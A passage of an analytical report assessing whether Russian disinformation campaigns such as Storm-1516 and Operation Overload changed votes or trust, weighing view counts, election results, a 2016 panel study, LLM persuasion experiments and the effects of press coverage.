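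| United States | USAID paid Hollywood stars to visit Ukraine | 4.2 million or 13 million, depending on the source |

The Moldovan figure, from The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*, is almost as large as the country's population. But it does not show how many viewers were Moldovan, and many of the stories about Sandu were in Western European languages. The French total likewise does not show how many viewers were French. Large totals can also combine many small audiences. For example, the forged emails linking Macron to Jeffrey Epstein averaged only about 540 views per post in NewsGuard's count, and some people must have seen several posts.

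The two American figures describe the same video. Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts* repeats ISD's figure of more than 4.2 million views. The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk* reports more than 13 million for the video and another 12 million for a thread summarising it. The two counts most likely included different copies of the video. The story's reported total could therefore be about 4 million views or 25 million, depending on the source used and whether the thread is included.

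The video was also highly unusual for Overload. Before the 2024 American election, none of the fake election-fraud videos examined in DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024) had passed 7,000 views, despite signs of artificial amplification. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* found more than 60 of the operation's TikTok accounts between 26 May and 30 June 2025. One had nearly 300,000 views and another had no engagement.

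Researchers at Clemson University used a more informative measure for an earlier Storm-1516 story, which falsely claimed that Zelensky had ordered the murder of an Egyptian journalist. The SGDSN reports that the story appeared in 35% of the posts on X containing the word "Zelensky" in the 48 hours after its release. This shows that a false story can make up a large share of the discussion about a person, although some of those posts would have come from the operation's own accounts.

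### What the election results can and cannot show

In Moldova, Russian operations tried to remove Sandu's party, PAS, from power. PAS kept its majority with 55 of the 101 seats, eight fewer than in 2021. In Germany, Russian operations attacked the Greens and the CDU and presented the AfD as a victim. The CDU and its Bavarian sister party won, and the AfD came second with about a fifth of the vote, roughly twice its share in 2021.

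The election results in Moldova and Germany cannot show on their own whether the campaigns worked, because that depends on what would have happened without them. PAS lost seats and the AfD gained votes, which could suggest that the campaigns had an effect, but PAS stayed in power and Merz became chancellor, which could suggest that they failed.

Many other things influenced these voters. Germans were worried about immigration and a weak economy, and Elon Musk openly supported the AfD. Moldovans were choosing between closer ties with the EU and closer ties with Russia, while the authorities were arresting suspected vote-buyers and excluding parties. The campaign against PAS may also have had two effects that cancelled each other out, losing the party some votes but winning it others from people angry about Russian interference.

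PAS's victory also does not prove that such operations are harmless, because Moldova defended itself with police raids and account removals. If those measures prevented the operations from having an effect, the result is evidence that the measures work.

Results from other elections do not settle whether the campaigns changed votes. In the spring of 2026, Storm-1516 published several dozen items about Hungary, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Viktor Orbán, who had often obstructed EU support for Ukraine, lost the Hungarian election, and two months later Nikol Pashinyan defeated opponents closer to Moscow in Armenia. These results suggest that the operations cannot decide elections at will, but they do not rule out an effect of one or two percentage points.

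A sound test would follow the same voters before and after a campaign and record which false stories each saw and how they voted. It would also compare them with similar voters who had not seen the stories. Otherwise, researchers could mistake existing distrust of a government for an effect of the stories, since people who already distrust it are more likely to come across attacks on it.

The test would also need about 40,000 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a one-point difference in vote share if each person were interviewed once. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce that number considerably, but researchers would still need to know what appeared in those people's feeds. According to the EEAS, most major platforms restrict access to the data that would show the scale of manipulation.

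### A panel study of the 2016 American election

The closest thing to such a test concerns an older Russian campaign. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election. They also collected posts by the accounts these users followed and identified which posts came from Russian accounts that Twitter had exposed.

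Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the campaign's posts in the eight months before the vote, but 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month, the median user's feed contained no Russian posts. The average was about four a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

The posts also mostly reached people who needed little persuading. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of them in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Some of the German stories similarly spread through Telegram channels whose readers were probably already hostile to the Greens and the CDU.

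Exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in political opinions, perceived polarisation or voting. The central estimate was a 0.18 percentage point reduction in Trump's vote share among the people surveyed, with a 90% interval from a 1.15-point loss to a 0.78-point gain. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, even a 0.78-point gain among them would have added less than 0.2 points to Trump's share across the whole electorate.

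This is good evidence against a large direct effect, but Eady and colleagues could not randomly assign who saw Russian posts. They knew only what was available in a user's feed, not what the user read. They also studied only one platform and did not measure the effect of the hacked emails that Russia released during the same campaign.

The findings may not apply fully to 2025 either. Storm-1516 relies on influencers with large followings, and X now recommends many posts from accounts users do not follow. Both could spread false stories beyond a small group of committed partisans. Moldova is also much smaller than the United States, so an operation with the same budget could reach a larger share of its voters.

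### What experiments with AI show

Recent experiments show that AI models can change the opinions of people who pay attention to them. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people who discussed a topic with a model were 3.5 percentage points more likely to share its position afterwards than people who had no conversation. The effect came mainly from models that researchers had instructed to argue for one side. Models that simply discussed the topic had no detectable effect.

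The study compares this effect with that of campaign advertisements, which moved vote choice by 0.7 points in one set of experiments, too little to distinguish from zero. The comparison makes the models look more persuasive relative to advertisements, because it is easier to change someone's answer about a policy than to change their vote.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harder test, with 6,157 participants in November 2025, in which four leading models of the time argued against opinions participants already held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest overall effect, 0.187 on the study's scale with a standard error of 0.051, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The ranking of the models is much less certain. On immigration, only GPT-5's effect was more than twice its standard error.

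An operator who used such a model would also have to hide who was behind it. In an experiment with 2,144 people, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a warning about a model's political bias made the model less persuasive and reduced the number of people who completely changed their minds. The warning concerned bias, not foreign control, but the result suggests that exposing a source can weaken its message even after the message has reached people.

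These experiments differ greatly from a social media feed. Participants agree to take part and read what the model writes, and the model can respond to their particular objections. Most of the known operations of 2025 published videos and articles that people could scroll past. The *PNAS Nexus* study of DCWeekly tested real propaganda articles, but its participants were also given the material to read.

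If one voter in 20 had a persuasive conversation with a covert chatbot, and votes among them moved by the full 3.5 points, the overall shift would be less than 0.2 points. That could still decide a very close election, but the operator would first have to get 5% of the electorate to talk to the chatbot, an obstacle that better models would not remove.

### Harm without changed votes

Some researchers think votes are the wrong thing to measure. *Storm-1516*, a paper from the Brussels think tank EPC, argues that the operation's point is "not so much to convince as to confuse". Julia Smirnova of CeMAS told Göbel (2025), in *Russian manipulation*, that Russia wants to destabilise democracies and spread mistrust, and is discrediting democratic institutions and independent journalism. A voter who believes none of the false scandals may still conclude that all politicians are corrupt and all news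 is unreliable.

The campaigns could plausibly erode trust, especially over several years. CREST calls such effects "chronic" and considers them particularly hard to measure, though it is possible in principle. If campaigns meant to confuse people are working, repeated surveys should show trust falling more among people who saw more of the material than among similar people who saw less. Eady and colleagues found no such relationship for perceived polarisation, but they did not test trust in elections or the press. Erosion of trust remains a reasonable worry, but there is little direct evidence for it.

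There is better evidence that the campaigns took up the time of newsrooms and officials, which they can do without persuading anyone. Recorded Future (2024) concluded that media organisations, fact-checkers and researchers were almost certainly Overload's main targets. Governments also have to respond. Egypt's interior ministry officially denied the story about the murdered journalist, who had never existed. Nobody has added up the hours spent on such work.

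Prominent politicians can do more damage by repeating a false story than the operation behind it could do alone. In November 2023, Storm-1516 claimed that Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. Meduza reports that JD Vance, then a senator, repeated the claim when explaining why he opposed further support for Ukraine. The brokers involved denied the sale.

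Vance's use of the story gave his supporters a false reason to agree with him, but it is not evidence that the story changed his mind. EDMO's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation threatening the public debate* notes that politicians may repeat such stories unknowingly or because the stories suit them. In the second case, the operation supplies an argument to politicians who already wanted one.

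The fake USAID video shows how small the foreign contribution can be. Allauigan, Chi and colleagues collected 167 posts on X from November 2024 to March 2025 that attacked the agency's funding of media and civil society groups. The posts had 1.69 billion views, and Musk accounted for 98.7% of the engagement. Even the higher estimate of the video's views, 13 million, equals less than 1% of that total. Musk and the administration were already attacking USAID, so the video can hardly explain why the agency lost its staff and funding.

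### Does publicity help the operators?

Sceptics argue that reports on foreign manipulation often mistake activity for influence. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, recalls that researchers sometimes found that an ominous-sounding network, such as one with 200,000 Chinese fake accounts, had spent months "yelling into the void". Small errors can also lead to exaggeration. The EPC paper says Storm-1516 conducted 77 operations "against Europe", but at least 12 of the 77 in the French analysis targeted the American presidential election.

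Such exaggeration may help the operators. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign of 2016 may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. If people believe that foreigners can easily swing an election, they have a reason to distrust any result they dislike. Operators also benefit directly. According to Recorded Future, Overload's operators hope that newsrooms will inadvertently report on their content. After the USAID video, experts quoted in City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) said that one success probably made the whole campaign worthwhile to its funders.

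But the operations would continue even if no one reported on them. CREST thinks Russian operators probably believe their work is effective, whether or not Western researchers can measure it, and so keep investing in it. Without public investigations, voters would not know who made the videos, and platforms would be under less pressure to remove the accounts.

Exposing a campaign does not always achieve much either. "Johnny Midnight", an X account with more than 630,000 followers, had published almost 60 Storm-1516 stories. X banned the account after Bloomberg contacted the company about it, then reinstated it a week later. REST Media, the outlet linked to Rybar that attacked Sandu, closed in March 2026 and blamed "sustained and coordinated pressure". The Gnida Project instead points to low readership, since most articles on REST Media's website had attracted fewer than a thousand views.

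How journalists report an operation matters more than whether they report it. A headline about a "flood" of Russian videos gives the operators something to show their funders and gives voters another reason for distrust. A report that a video had 7,000 views, many of them from bots, still identifies the fake but makes the operators look much less powerful. Journalists gain little by ignoring a story that has already reached millions of people or that a senator has repeated.
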